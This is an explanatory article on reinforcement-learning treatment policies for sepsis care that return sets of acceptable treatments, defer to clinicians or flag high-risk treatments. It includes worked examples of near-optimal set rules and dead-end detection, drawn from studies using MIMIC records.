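# Set-valued and abstaining treatment policies for intensive care

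## What is a treatment policy that leaves the choice to the clinician?

A treatment policy is a rule that takes a patient's current condition and returns a treatment. Researchers can learn such rules from hospital records, and most of those learned for intensive care return exactly one treatment for each condition. A set-valued policy returns several acceptable treatments and leaves the choice among them to the clinician. An abstaining policy sometimes returns no recommendation, so the clinician decides unaided; researchers call this deferral. Both designs address the fact that records of past patients often give no good reason to prefer one treatment to all the others.

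Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's abnormal response to an infection causes life-threatening organ failure. The systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* gives an estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Clinicians raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Surplus fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs, and vasopressors also carry risks. The clinician therefore has to decide repeatedly, over several days, how much of each to give based on how the patient has responded so far.

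Sepsis guidelines are more specific about initial treatment than about what follows. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline group, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (about two litres for a 70 kg adult), then vasopressors if blood pressure remains low. It recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. For patients whose organs still lack blood flow after the initial fluid, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. The review article *Sepsis* reports that two earlier trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive fluids and the comparison strategy. The guideline therefore leaves clinicians to decide much of what researchers have tried to automate.

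### From hospital records to a decision problem

Studies usually take their data from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an anonymised database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. They usually apply offline reinforcement learning, which learns a rule for a sequence of decisions from past records alone, without trying new actions on patients. Most later studies follow the template of *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the third version of the database. That study divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings, called states. The policy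 cannot distinguish between two patients in the same state.

An action is the treatment that clinicians gave during a block. Komorowski and colleagues defined 25 actions by combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. For each, one level meant no drug and the other four were the quartiles of the doses in the records. Their highest fluid level began at about 530 mL per block. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) moved the fluid boundaries to 500 mL, one litre and two litres on the advice of a critical-care physician, so the same action can mean different doses in different studies. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. In Komorowski's 2018 study, it was +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived for 90 days, −100 if the patient died, and zero at every earlier step.

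Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, still use four-hour blocks and 25 actions, but a language model now proposes the doses. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticized the block length because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover under vasopressors within a single block. The block's summary then shows normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn from it to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. One- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall, but only in one of two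 training set-ups. For insulin infusions in intensive care, Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, replaced fixed blocks with a decision at each blood glucose measurement.

Four more terms recur in everything that follows.

An action value, or Q-value, is the expected total reward of giving a treatment now and following a stated policy afterwards. Suppose that 85 of 100 patients in some state survive if they receive a small dose of fluid now and the policy's treatments from then on. The action value is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70. If a moderate dose leads to 84 survivors, its action value is 68. (Komorowski and colleagues also shrank later rewards by one per cent per block, which barely alters such a comparison.)

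The behaviour policy describes what clinicians did in the records, as the probability of each treatment in each state. If a state covers 200 blocks, and clinicians gave the small dose in 120, the moderate dose in 70 and norepinephrine in 10, the probabilities are 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The FENICE study, which *Fluids in sepsis* summarises, found significant variability in the type, rate and volume of fluid given to intensive-care patients. Learning depends on this variation, because if all clinicians treated alike, there would be no different treatments to compare.

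Data support is the number of similar patients in the records who received a given treatment. If the 200 blocks came from 200 different patients, norepinephrine would have a support of ten, and a treatment that nobody gave would have a support of zero. As Pei and colleagues note, a grid of 25 actions does not ensure enough cases of every action in every state. By a rough count, the 2018 study had a little under 200,000 training decisions, from about 13,700 patients with an average of about 14 blocks each. Its 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations. An even spread of treatments would give about ten decisions per combination, but clinicians used some treatments much more than others. In the second database that Komorowski and colleagues used, patients received vasopressors only 17 per cent of the time, although 20 of the 25 actions include one.

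Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would have performed, using records made under a different policy. One common method reweights past patients. Suppose clinicians gave the new policy's recommended treatment with probability 0.35 in a patient's first block and 0.5 in the second. A patient who received both recommended treatments counts as 1 / (0.35 × 0.5), or about 5.7 patients, to stand in for similar patients who received something else. A patient whose treatment differed in either block counts as zero. Few patients match the new policy throughout a long stay. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) were left with an average of 25 usable patients out of 3,855.

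### The single answer of the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues named their system the AI Clinician. It compares the action values of the permitted treatments in the patient's state and recommends the highest:

π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

Here π is the policy, s the state and a the action. For each block, the system outputs one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor. Across 79,073 admissions in the second database, it recommended on average less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. Its estimated median value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. These values come from off-policy evaluation, and no patient was treated on the system's advice. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, the same team described the work as a proof of concept and nowhere near ready as a medical device.

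A policy that recommends only the treatment with the highest value doesn't show how much better that treatment is than the alternatives. With the values of 70 and 68 above, it would recommend the small dose because of one extra survivor in 100, and the clinician would learn nothing about the second-best option. Tang and colleagues argue that a reward based only on survival makes such near-ties common, since different doses may keep patients alive about equally well but have different side effects. When they accepted treatments within five per cent of the best value, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment.

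The highest value can also be based on very few patients. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the training records. That threshold is low, because if four of five patients survive, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. In their reply, they offered the further reassurance that in 513 of the 750 states, more than five per cent of the clinicians had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, no more than five per cent had chosen it.

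In an experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records contained many bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost no cases of minimal treatment. The algorithm therefore favoured the option it had little data on. Jeter and colleagues reported a similar problem in their re-creation of the AI Clinician, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected, reasonably, that the re-creation was a different model with a different cohort, and that one patient's trajectory proves little.

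A single recommendation can also be unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The recommendations from the four repeat runs agreed with those from the first only 26 per cent of the time. The model was deliberately simple, but a clinician who saw only one run would not have known that the others mostly disagreed with it.

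### What a policy can return

Instead of one answer, a policy can return any of several outputs. The examples below refer to the grid of 25 dose combinations.

| Output | Example at one decision |
|---|---|
| One treatment | Small fluid dose, no vasopressor |
| A set | Small or moderate fluid dose, no vasopressor |
| A set with flags | The same two options, with a warning that few similar patients received the moderate dose |
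| The full list | All 25 combinations, none preferred |
| Deferral | No recommendation |

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) brings most of these policies under one definition. A set-valued policy assigns each patient a subset of the available treatments. A subset with one member is an ordinary recommendation, and the full list expresses no confidence in any treatment over another. A policy that either names one treatment or defers is therefore a set-valued policy that uses only those two extremes. The paper studies one-off decisions, with applications in trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation, but the definition also applies to the repeated decisions of sepsis care.

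A set-valued policy needs a convention for handling the empty set. Tang and colleagues exclude it by definition, so their policies always return at least one treatment. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues allow it but replace it with the full list before they evaluate a policy. Although an empty set may mean that no treatment met the standard for inclusion, and a full list that none failed it, neither narrows the clinician's choice, so both amount to deferral. Neither should look on a screen like advice to withhold drugs, because "no fluid and no vasopressor" is one of the 25 actions and a policy can recommend it with confidence.

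This convention also distinguishes two measures with similar names. Recommendation coverage is the share of decisions for which a policy returns less than the full list. A coverage guarantee states that the set contains an optimal treatment with at least a given probability, say 90 per cent. A policy that always returned all 25 combinations would meet any such guarantee but have a recommendation coverage of zero.

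### Three reasons for handing over the choice

A policy may leave the choice to the clinician because the treatments are about equally good, because the data don't show which is better, or because the clinician is likely to choose better. The output gives little indication of which reason applies. Suppose a 58-year-old woman in septic shock has already received two litres of fluid and has a mean arterial pressure of 57 mm Hg, and the policy can choose only between more fluid and a low dose of norepinephrine. It could return both treatments for any of the three reasons.

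If 2,000 comparable patients received each treatment and 80 per cent survived either way, give or take two percentage points, the treatments have similar survival rates, and more records would hardly change that. The patient or her clinician can then choose by side effects, preference or available equipment.

Alternatively, the records may include only ten comparable patients for each treatment, with eight surviving after fluid and six after norepinephrine. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for survival are then about 44 to 97 per cent for fluid and 26 to 88 per cent for norepinephrine. One treatment may be much better than the other, but twenty patients are too few to tell which. More records could answer the question, and until then it would be wrong to read the output as meaning that either treatment will do.

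In the third case, clinicians know something that is missing from the records. Suppose that half of the patients with her readings have a weakened heart, which is visible on a bedside ultrasound but not recorded in the database. Among them, 70 per cent would survive with fluid and 84 per cent with norepinephrine. Among the rest, 90 per cent would survive with fluid and 68 per cent with norepinephrine. Giving everyone fluid would save 80 in 100 and giving everyone norepinephrine would save 76, but clinicians who use the scan to choose would save 87. If past clinicians chose this way, the records would show 90 per cent survival after fluid, and an algorithm would overestimate fluid's benefit for the whole group. Recording the scan would correct this error, but adding more records of the same kind would not. In this case the policy should leave the choice to the clinician even if its estimates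 look precise, though its designers have to assume or find out that clinicians have this advantage.

Published methods do not always separate the cases. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues distinguish their approach from methods that defer because the expert may have information the records lack. Their own policies defer when treatments are statistically indistinguishable or uncertainty is high, which covers both a true tie and a shortage of data. In real sepsis data, Tang and colleagues found that their policy sometimes rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. They suggested that some patients are so ill that high doses and no drugs lead to similar outcomes, which would be a true tie. The same result could also arise because few of the sickest patients went untreated, a shortage that misled the policies of Gottesman and colleagues, or because clinicians withheld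 the drugs for reasons the database does not contain.

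## How does a policy find treatments that are nearly as good as the best?

A policy can build a set by taking the treatment with the highest action value and adding every other treatment whose value is close to it. This is harder when decisions are sequential, because the value of a dose given now depends on later treatments, which a policy that returns sets leaves undecided.

In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014, first published in a journal in 2011), Milani Fard and Pineau introduced the approach that later work builds on. Their policies return at least one treatment in every state and guarantee a minimum expected outcome, whichever of the returned treatments the clinician picks. They saw such policies as useful when the best few treatments differ very little, or when the data are too sparse to show which is best. Their method handles only the first case.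 They left sparse data to future work, although it matters a great deal when the values come from hospital records.

### A guarantee against the worst choice

The guarantee rests on a worst-case value. For a set-valued policy π, Tang and colleagues define it with two linked equations:

V^π(s) = min_{a ∈ π(s)} Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of treatment a in state s, s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The minimum assumes the worst case, in which the clinician picks the listed treatment with the lowest value now and at every later decision. Any other way of choosing from the sets does at least as well.

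A policy is near-optimal if its worst-case value stays close to V*(s), the value of always giving the best treatment:

V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s) for every state s

The margin ζ (zeta) lies between 0 and 1. At ζ = 0.05, even the worst sequence of choices keeps at least 95 per cent of the best achievable value. Adding a treatment to a set never improves the worst case, so a search can start with small sets and stop expanding any set whose worst case falls below the limit given by ζ.

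Milani Fard and Pineau searched in this way for the largest sets that satisfied the condition. They tested the method on data from a trial in which more than 4,000 patients with depression went through up to four steps of treatment. At the second step, the policy offered patients with the mildest symptoms one treatment at a margin of 1 per cent, two at 1.5 per cent and four at 2 per cent. Over the same range, computing time rose from 3.5 seconds to about two minutes. They suggested showing doctors the results for several margins, so that a doctor who wanted to rely more on personal judgement could use a wider one.

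That problem had only 304 combinations of state and treatment. The search time grows exponentially with the number of combinations, so the search would be far too slow for the 18,750 in the usual sepsis set-up. The search also needs a model of how likely each treatment is to move a patient from one state to another.

### Sets from competing outcomes

A set can also arise because different treatments do well on different outcomes. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, used data from an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs in 1,460 patients with schizophrenia, not intensive care patients. They scored each of five initial drugs on psychotic symptoms and body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain. If one drug controls symptoms best but adds the most weight, and another does the reverse, neither ranks above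 the other until someone decides how much each outcome matters.

The standard approach removes a drug only if another is better on both outcomes. This left an average of 4.14 of the five drugs per patient state. Lizotte and Laber considered the test too crude because it removes a drug that is trivially worse on both outcomes but keeps one that is trivially better on one and far worse on the other. They defined "practical domination", in which drug A dominates drug B if B is not better by more than a set amount on either outcome and is worse by more than that amount on at least one. In the trial they set the amount at 2.5 percentile points.

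This definition is flawed because A can dominate B, and B can dominate C, without A dominating C, so considering an additional drug can make the set smaller. The paper therefore removed drugs by a stricter test, which removes B only if it is no better than A on any outcome, and used practical domination only to attach warnings. Even after excluding the drugs with warnings, an average of 4.30 drugs remained.

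Assumptions about later decisions had a larger effect. Those averages include every drug that is acceptable under at least one way of continuing treatment. When Lizotte and Laber counted only drugs that were acceptable under every continuation they considered, the average fell to 2.56. They also left accounting for uncertainty in the estimated values to future work.

### A relative or a fixed margin

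Tang and colleagues went back to a single outcome, survival. They defined the acceptable loss as a proportion of the best value rather than a fixed number of points.

Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0, and the best treatment gives one patient a 90 per cent chance of survival and a much sicker patient a 20 per cent chance. A fixed margin of ten points would allow treatments that lower these chances to 80 and 10 per cent, which halves the sicker patient's chance of survival. A relative margin of 10 per cent would allow treatments that lower them to 81 and 18 per cent. Tang and colleagues argue that a loss tolerable in a healthy state could be devastating in a sick one.

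However, the relative margin permits nine extra deaths per 100 healthier patients, nearly doubling their death rate from 10 to 19 per cent, but only two extra deaths per 100 sicker patients. Whether that is preferable is an ethical judgement.

Fixed margins have a practical drawback as well. If each decision may lose up to ε points, the total loss can reach ε / (1 − γ). With the discount factor of 0.99 that Tang and colleagues used for sepsis, this is a hundred times the loss at one decision. Guaranteeing a total loss of at most five points would mean accepting only treatments within 0.05 points of the best. (The bound allows for an endless stay, so it is harsher than a three-day record requires.)

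### Why it is not enough to compare optimal values

A simple rule would compute the optimal action values Q*, which assume the best treatment at every later decision, and keep every treatment within the margin:

π(s) = {a : Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)}

Tang and colleagues show that the guarantee does not hold under this rule. The rule calculates the value of the current treatment as if the clinician will make the best choice at every later step, but the policy will also offer imperfect options at those steps.

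In one example, a patient needs two treatments in a row. Survival is worth 100, death is worth 0, and there is no discounting. The first treatment can be A, B or C, which keep the patient alive with probabilities 1.00, 0.99 and 0.91. A patient who is still alive then receives D or E, which lead to survival with probabilities 1.00 and 0.91. The best plan, A followed by D, is worth 100, so with ζ = 0.1 the policy must guarantee at least 90.

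At the second decision D is worth 100 and E is worth 91. Both clear the threshold, so all the rules discussed here keep both. They differ in the value they assign to the first treatment:

| | Simple rule | Near-greedy rule | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed value of the second decision | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Value assigned to A | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Value assigned to B | 99 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
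| Value assigned to C | 91 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| First treatments kept | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| Actual worst case | 82.8 | 90.1 | 91 |

The simple rule keeps C because 91 per cent is above the 90 per cent threshold. But a clinician may choose C and then E, and the patient's chance of survival is then 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8 per cent. Two choices that each lose 9 per cent lose over 17 per cent together.

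These losses compound over longer stays. A 72-hour record has up to 18 four-hour blocks, and losing 5 per cent in each block would leave about 40 per cent of the best value. In a simulated path-finding task, Tang and colleagues found that the simple rule lost more than its margin allowed, even when the margin was small. With a larger margin, it produced a policy whose worst case was below 10 per cent of the optimum.

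### The conservative and near-greedy rules

The conservative rule assumes that later decisions will use up the whole margin. It keeps a treatment if

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ζ)E[V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)

In the example, it values the second decision at 90, although the worst available treatment there is worth 91. This slightly overcautious estimate is enough to exclude B.

The problem is more serious when all the reward comes at the end, as in most sepsis studies. At every earlier step r(s, a) is zero, so (1 − ζ) appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. A treatment must then be exactly as good as the best to qualify. When survival is the only reward, the conservative rule therefore allows no near-equivalent treatments, however wide the margin, until a decision that could end the record.

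The near-greedy rule, which Tang and colleagues propose, uses the worst-case value of the sets that the policy will really offer:

π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)}

In the example, it assigns the second decision a value of 91, so B just qualifies and C does not. The guarantee holds, with a worst case of 90.1.

Another solution would be to offer A, B and C at first but only D afterwards. This policy would have a worst case of 91 and list four treatments, as many as the near-greedy policy. The decisions share a single margin, and the near-greedy rule works backwards from the end, so late decisions use it first. A clinician might well prefer to have the choice early. In a small simulated problem, Tang and colleagues found that the rule offered nearly as many treatments overall as the exhaustive search. At a margin of 4 per cent, it offered an average of 2.25 treatments per state, compared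 with 2.5 for the largest possible sets.

### Learning the sets from records

The near-greedy rule has a circular definition, since the sets depend on worst-case values and those values depend on the sets. The algorithm of Tang and colleagues improves both together. It first estimates V* with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts action values towards observed results. It then sets all the worst-case values to zero and works through recorded decisions one at a time:

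1. Take a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state.
2. List the treatments in the next state whose current estimates reach (1 − ζ)V*.
3. If the list has any members, add the discounted value of the worst one to the reward. If it is empty, use the best treatment in the next state instead.
4. Move the estimate for the original state and treatment a small step towards that total.

In the two-decision example, the estimates for D and E settle at 100 and 91. After that, a patient who survives treatment B contributes 91 to B's estimate and a patient who dies contributes 0, and B's estimate settles near 90.1. The algorithm needs no model of how patients move between states, and it avoids the exhaustive search.

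Tang and colleagues proved that a near-greedy policy exists, is unique and can be learned in this way if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. The proof that it can be learned also relies on the usual technical assumptions, including unlimited updates for every state and treatment. The conservative rule needs only non-negative rewards.

Their counterexample shows that a cycle can leave no set of actions that satisfies the definition. It has two states in which moving right leads towards a reward of 1 and moving left leads back, with a discount factor of 0.9 and ζ = 0.2. If the policy excludes "left" from the second state, a single step back is worth 0.81, above the threshold of 0.8, so the rule should include it. But once the policy includes "left", the worst case is going back and forth forever with no reward, so the rule should exclude it.

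Sepsis patients can also return to a state they have left, because the usual 750 states group patients by their readings and not by how long they have been in intensive care. Adding elapsed time to the state would remove these cycles, as Tang and colleagues suggest, but it would also divide the same records among many more states.

### What the method found in sepsis records

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, of whom 2,883 died. They split the patients into training (70 per cent), validation (10 per cent) and test (20 per cent) sets. They sorted the records into 750 states and allowed only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times in a state. If no treatment met that minimum, they allowed the most common one.

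The sepsis study scored survival as +100 and death in hospital as −100, so it met neither of the main conditions for the guarantee. With negative scores, even the best treatment in a state can fail the test. If it is worth −40, then 95 per cent of that value is −38, which is higher than −40. In such states the algorithm falls back on the value of the best treatment. The simulations had also shown unstable learning at discount factors close to 1, and the sepsis study used 0.99. Tang and colleagues report that the estimates levelled off over a million training episodes, which is reassuring but does not prove convergence.

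At ζ = 0.05, the margin at which half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment, two off-policy estimators gave these values on the test patients, with standard errors (both estimators combine reweighted patient records with a model of outcomes):

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One best treatment | 91.6 ± 0.31 | 92.2 ± 0.23 |
| Sets at ζ = 0.05 | 84.3 ± 0.63 | 89.7 ± 0.32 |

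The clinicians' observed average was 73.1 ± 0.97. Offering sets lowered the estimated value by 8 per cent by one method and just under 3 per cent by the other. Ignoring discounting, that is between one and four extra deaths per 100 patients. The calculation spread nearly all the probability over the treatments in each set, so these figures are for a mixture of choices rather than the worst one. If the 8 per cent figure is right, the loss from the worst choices must exceed the 5 per cent margin. The two estimates for the sets also differ by 5.4 points, many times their standard errors, which account only for the chance selection of test patients.

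The most common recommendations were fluids without a vasopressor, and the policy often grouped neighbouring fluid volumes together. Tang and colleagues, who interpreted the results with a critical-care physician on their team, suggest that grouping fluid volumes this way makes sense for some patient states but not all. At low fluid doses, the policy often grouped similar vasopressor doses.

When Tang and colleagues divided the states into quartiles by V*, healthier states had larger sets on average than sicker ones. They suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but the scoring alone could produce the same pattern. With survival scored as 100 and death as −100, a patient with a 95 per cent chance of survival has a value of 90, so a 5 per cent margin is 4.5 points, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. At a 60 per cent chance, the value is 20 and the margin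 shrinks to half a percentage point. Scoring death as 0 would widen these margins to 4.75 and 3 percentage points without changing which treatment ranks first. Under either scoring, severely ill patients would tend to get narrower sets, even when the records contain few patients like them.

The scoring also affects how to interpret the strangest result, the pairing of very high doses of both drugs with no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues attribute this to extreme illness, but the rule can accept two treatments only where V* is at least zero, which means a survival chance of roughly one half or better under the best treatment. If they applied the rule as written, the pairing cannot come from states where most patients were expected to die whatever the clinician did. Patients with a fair chance of survival would have to do about equally well with maximal treatment and with none, which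 is much harder to believe. A more ordinary explanation is that one of the 750 states can contain both patients who do not need the drugs and patients whom high doses are keeping alive. The two groups could have matching survival rates even though neither could safely receive the other's treatment.

### Do equal estimates mean equal treatments?

The margin doesn't account for how many patients each estimate is based on, so the same margin applies to a treatment given five times and one given 500 times.

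In a state with 90 per cent survival, a 5 per cent margin under the ±100 scoring corresponds to two percentage points of survival. By a rough calculation, estimating the difference in survival between two treatments to within two points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,700 patients on each. The training records contain an average of about 270 decisions per state, divided among all the treatments. The comparison is not exact, because the algorithm also draws on what happens in later states, but the shortfall is large.

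The policy can exclude a treatment that is as good as the best, or include one that is much worse. Suppose two treatments both have a true survival rate of 90 per cent and ten patients received each. The observed rates will match only about 31 per cent of the time. Otherwise they will differ by at least ten percentage points, and a 5 per cent margin will exclude one of the treatments. If the true rates are 90 and 70 per cent, the observed rates will still match about 12 per cent of the time, and the policy will present the worse treatment as equivalent. Some states may also have had a single recommendation only because no second treatment reached the minimum of five. The finding that half of the states had several acceptable treatments is therefore a poor guide to how often treatments are equivalent.

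Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested more directly whether intensive-care records contain a usable signal about treatment. They used hourly data on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, and from eICU, which covers many hospitals. They trained 81 models to predict how three measures of severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the actual doses of fluid and vasopressor over that period, and others received the average dose for every patient. If the doses made a visible difference, the models given the actual doses should have predicted better.

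Prediction errors were almost the same with and without the real doses. When Park and colleagues shuffled the doses between cases or set them to zero, the error changed by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation on any of the three measures. A second set of models predicted the doses poorly from the patient's condition, especially for fluids, so treatment did vary between similar patients, and uniform care doesn't fully explain the result. Park and colleagues concluded that the variation was too small to produce measurable differences in outcome.

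This supports the view that many treatments are indistinguishable in the records, but it does not show that they are equivalent. Clinicians may give more vasopressor to patients they expect to deteriorate. If the drug prevents the deterioration, those patients will look much like patients who never needed it, and the dose will appear to make no difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the dose information, that their method of filling in missing data may have made patients look too similar, and that a better description of treatment might reveal an effect. The result also concerns severity over 18 hours rather than survival, and a weak effect across all patients could hide a strong one in a few states.

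Randomised trials give better evidence than learned values do that neighbouring fluid doses are nearly equivalent. Mortality was similar in both arms of CLOVERS and of CLASSIC, which fits the policy's grouping of similar volumes. No comparable evidence supports treating maximal doses and no drugs as interchangeable. If a policy groups those two, it is more likely that the state or the data are inadequate than that a clinician should be offered the choice.

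### Newer versions of the near-optimal set

Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, repair the problem with negative values. They keep a treatment if its estimated value is at least

max Q − ε|max Q|

where max Q is the highest estimated value in that state. With a best value of −40 and a margin of 5 per cent, the threshold becomes −42 instead of −38, so the best treatment always qualifies. The margin still shrinks to nothing as the best value approaches zero, which under ±100 scoring means a patient with an even chance of survival.

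Their method works backwards from the last decision, keeping a separate value function for each acceptable way of continuing treatment. They designed it for past clinical data but demonstrate it only on simulated examples, including one of tumour growth and drug toxicity. Yazzourh and Moodie point out that a small difference between two estimates may reflect statistical variability more than a clinical difference. Their condition still compares only the estimates, so it cannot distinguish between the two. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues account for uncertainty by using confidence bounds instead of a margin to define the set, but their method is for one-off decisions.

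The worst-case assumption may not be needed, because people do not choose at random, let alone as badly as possible. Milani Fard and Pineau tested this with a web game in which players clicked through Wikipedia pages to find a target word. Some players saw highlighted suggestions from a set-valued policy with a margin of 10 per cent. For the word "marriage", players with suggestions found the target 2.63 times on average, compared with 1.94 for players without them and 1.88 for the computer alone. Suggestions improved results by a statistically significant amount for three of the four words reported. On the fourth, the computer was much weaker than the players.

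Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, ran a larger test with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. In each state of the game, the researchers rescaled the computer's action values to run from 0 to 1, then offered the actions within a chosen distance of the best, with a little randomness added. They chose the distance that led to the highest scores in actual play, so they needed no assumption about how badly people might choose. Players with the sets scored about 30 per cent higher than players without them and over 2 per cent higher than the computer alone. Tuning the distance this way takes thousands of live attempts, which an intensive-care unit cannot provide. The players also could not choose anything outside the set, whereas a clinician who disagreed with every option could ignore them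 all.

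## Can a policy rule treatments out and leave the rest open?

A policy can also start with the full list of treatments and remove those that look dangerous, without working out which of the others is best. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to sepsis in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, under the name dead-end discovery. They adapted a theory from *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, where Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) developed it to make exploration safer for agents that learn by trial and error, for example in video games.

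### Dead-ends and the security condition

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. Death may still be hours or days away, so clinicians may not notice that the patient has reached one. The opposite is a rescue state, from which the right treatments would certainly lead to recovery, though most patients are in neither state.

The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a risky treatment. Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that treatment a in state s leads to a dead-end at the next step, and F_D(s, a) the probability that it leads to immediate death. Then, for any λ between 0 and 1:

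if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the treatment. In an example from Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, if a treatment leads to a dead-end or death more than 80 per cent of the time, the policy should choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

This requirement is weak, because a policy may choose a treatment with a 30 per cent risk up to 70 per cent of the time, even if another treatment carries no risk. The condition is also only useful while the patient can still be saved. Inside a dead-end, no policy can satisfy it, because it sets the limit for every treatment, including "no drugs", to zero.

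### From two value functions to a warning

Hospital records do not label dead-ends, so P_D and F_D are unknown. Fatemi and colleagues instead learn two action values from the final outcomes. Q_D comes from a reward of −1 for death and zero otherwise, and Q_R from a reward of +1 for recovery and zero otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards. If the values are exact (marked with a star), then for any treatment in any state

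−Q_D* = P_D + F_D + M_D

M_D is the probability that the patient avoids a dead-end for now but dies later despite the best possible treatment. So −Q_D* is the lowest achievable risk of death after treatment a, and 1 + Q_D* is the highest achievable chance of recovery. Because M_D is never negative, any policy that keeps π(s, a) at or below 1 + Q_D* also satisfies the security condition.

If every stay ends in recovery or death, Q_R* equals 1 + Q_D* and adds no information beyond Q_D*. In practice, two neural networks estimate the values separately and make different errors, so the method raises a flag only when both estimates cross their thresholds. A red flag requires Q_D ≤ −0.25 and Q_R ≤ 0.75, and a yellow flag requires Q_D ≤ −0.15 and Q_R ≤ 0.85.

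Suppose a patient has three options, with these results per 100 similar patients:

| Treatment | Dead-end or death next | Later death despite best treatment | Q_D | Q_R | Flag | Highest permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fluid dose | 20 | 10 | −0.30 | 0.70 | Red | 70% |
| Low-dose norepinephrine | 6 | 12 | −0.18 | 0.82 | Yellow | 82% |
| Small fluid dose | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | 0.90 | None | 90% |

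Under this policy, the large fluid dose gets a strong warning, and the clinician chooses among the other treatments. The method flags the state itself using the median value across all treatments. Here the medians are −0.18 and 0.82, which gives a yellow flag. The highest value would be a worse guide because the highest of 25 estimates is often an overestimate.

A red flag therefore means an estimated risk of death of at least 25 per cent, which is far from a dead-end, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading it as one. The estimate is also not well calibrated. To help the networks learn from rare deaths, the researchers added two final steps from patients who died to every 62 ordinary training examples. By a rough count, this made such steps five times as common as in the records, which inflates the estimated risk. But the networks tend to overestimate values, which lowers the estimated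 risk.

### How often did the warnings appear?

The sepsis experiment used 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last observation. It kept the usual four-hour blocks and 25 treatments, but a neural network summarised each patient's history in 64 numbers instead of assigning the patient to one of 750 groups. The test set contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. The table gives the share with a red flag at different times before the end of the record:

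| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

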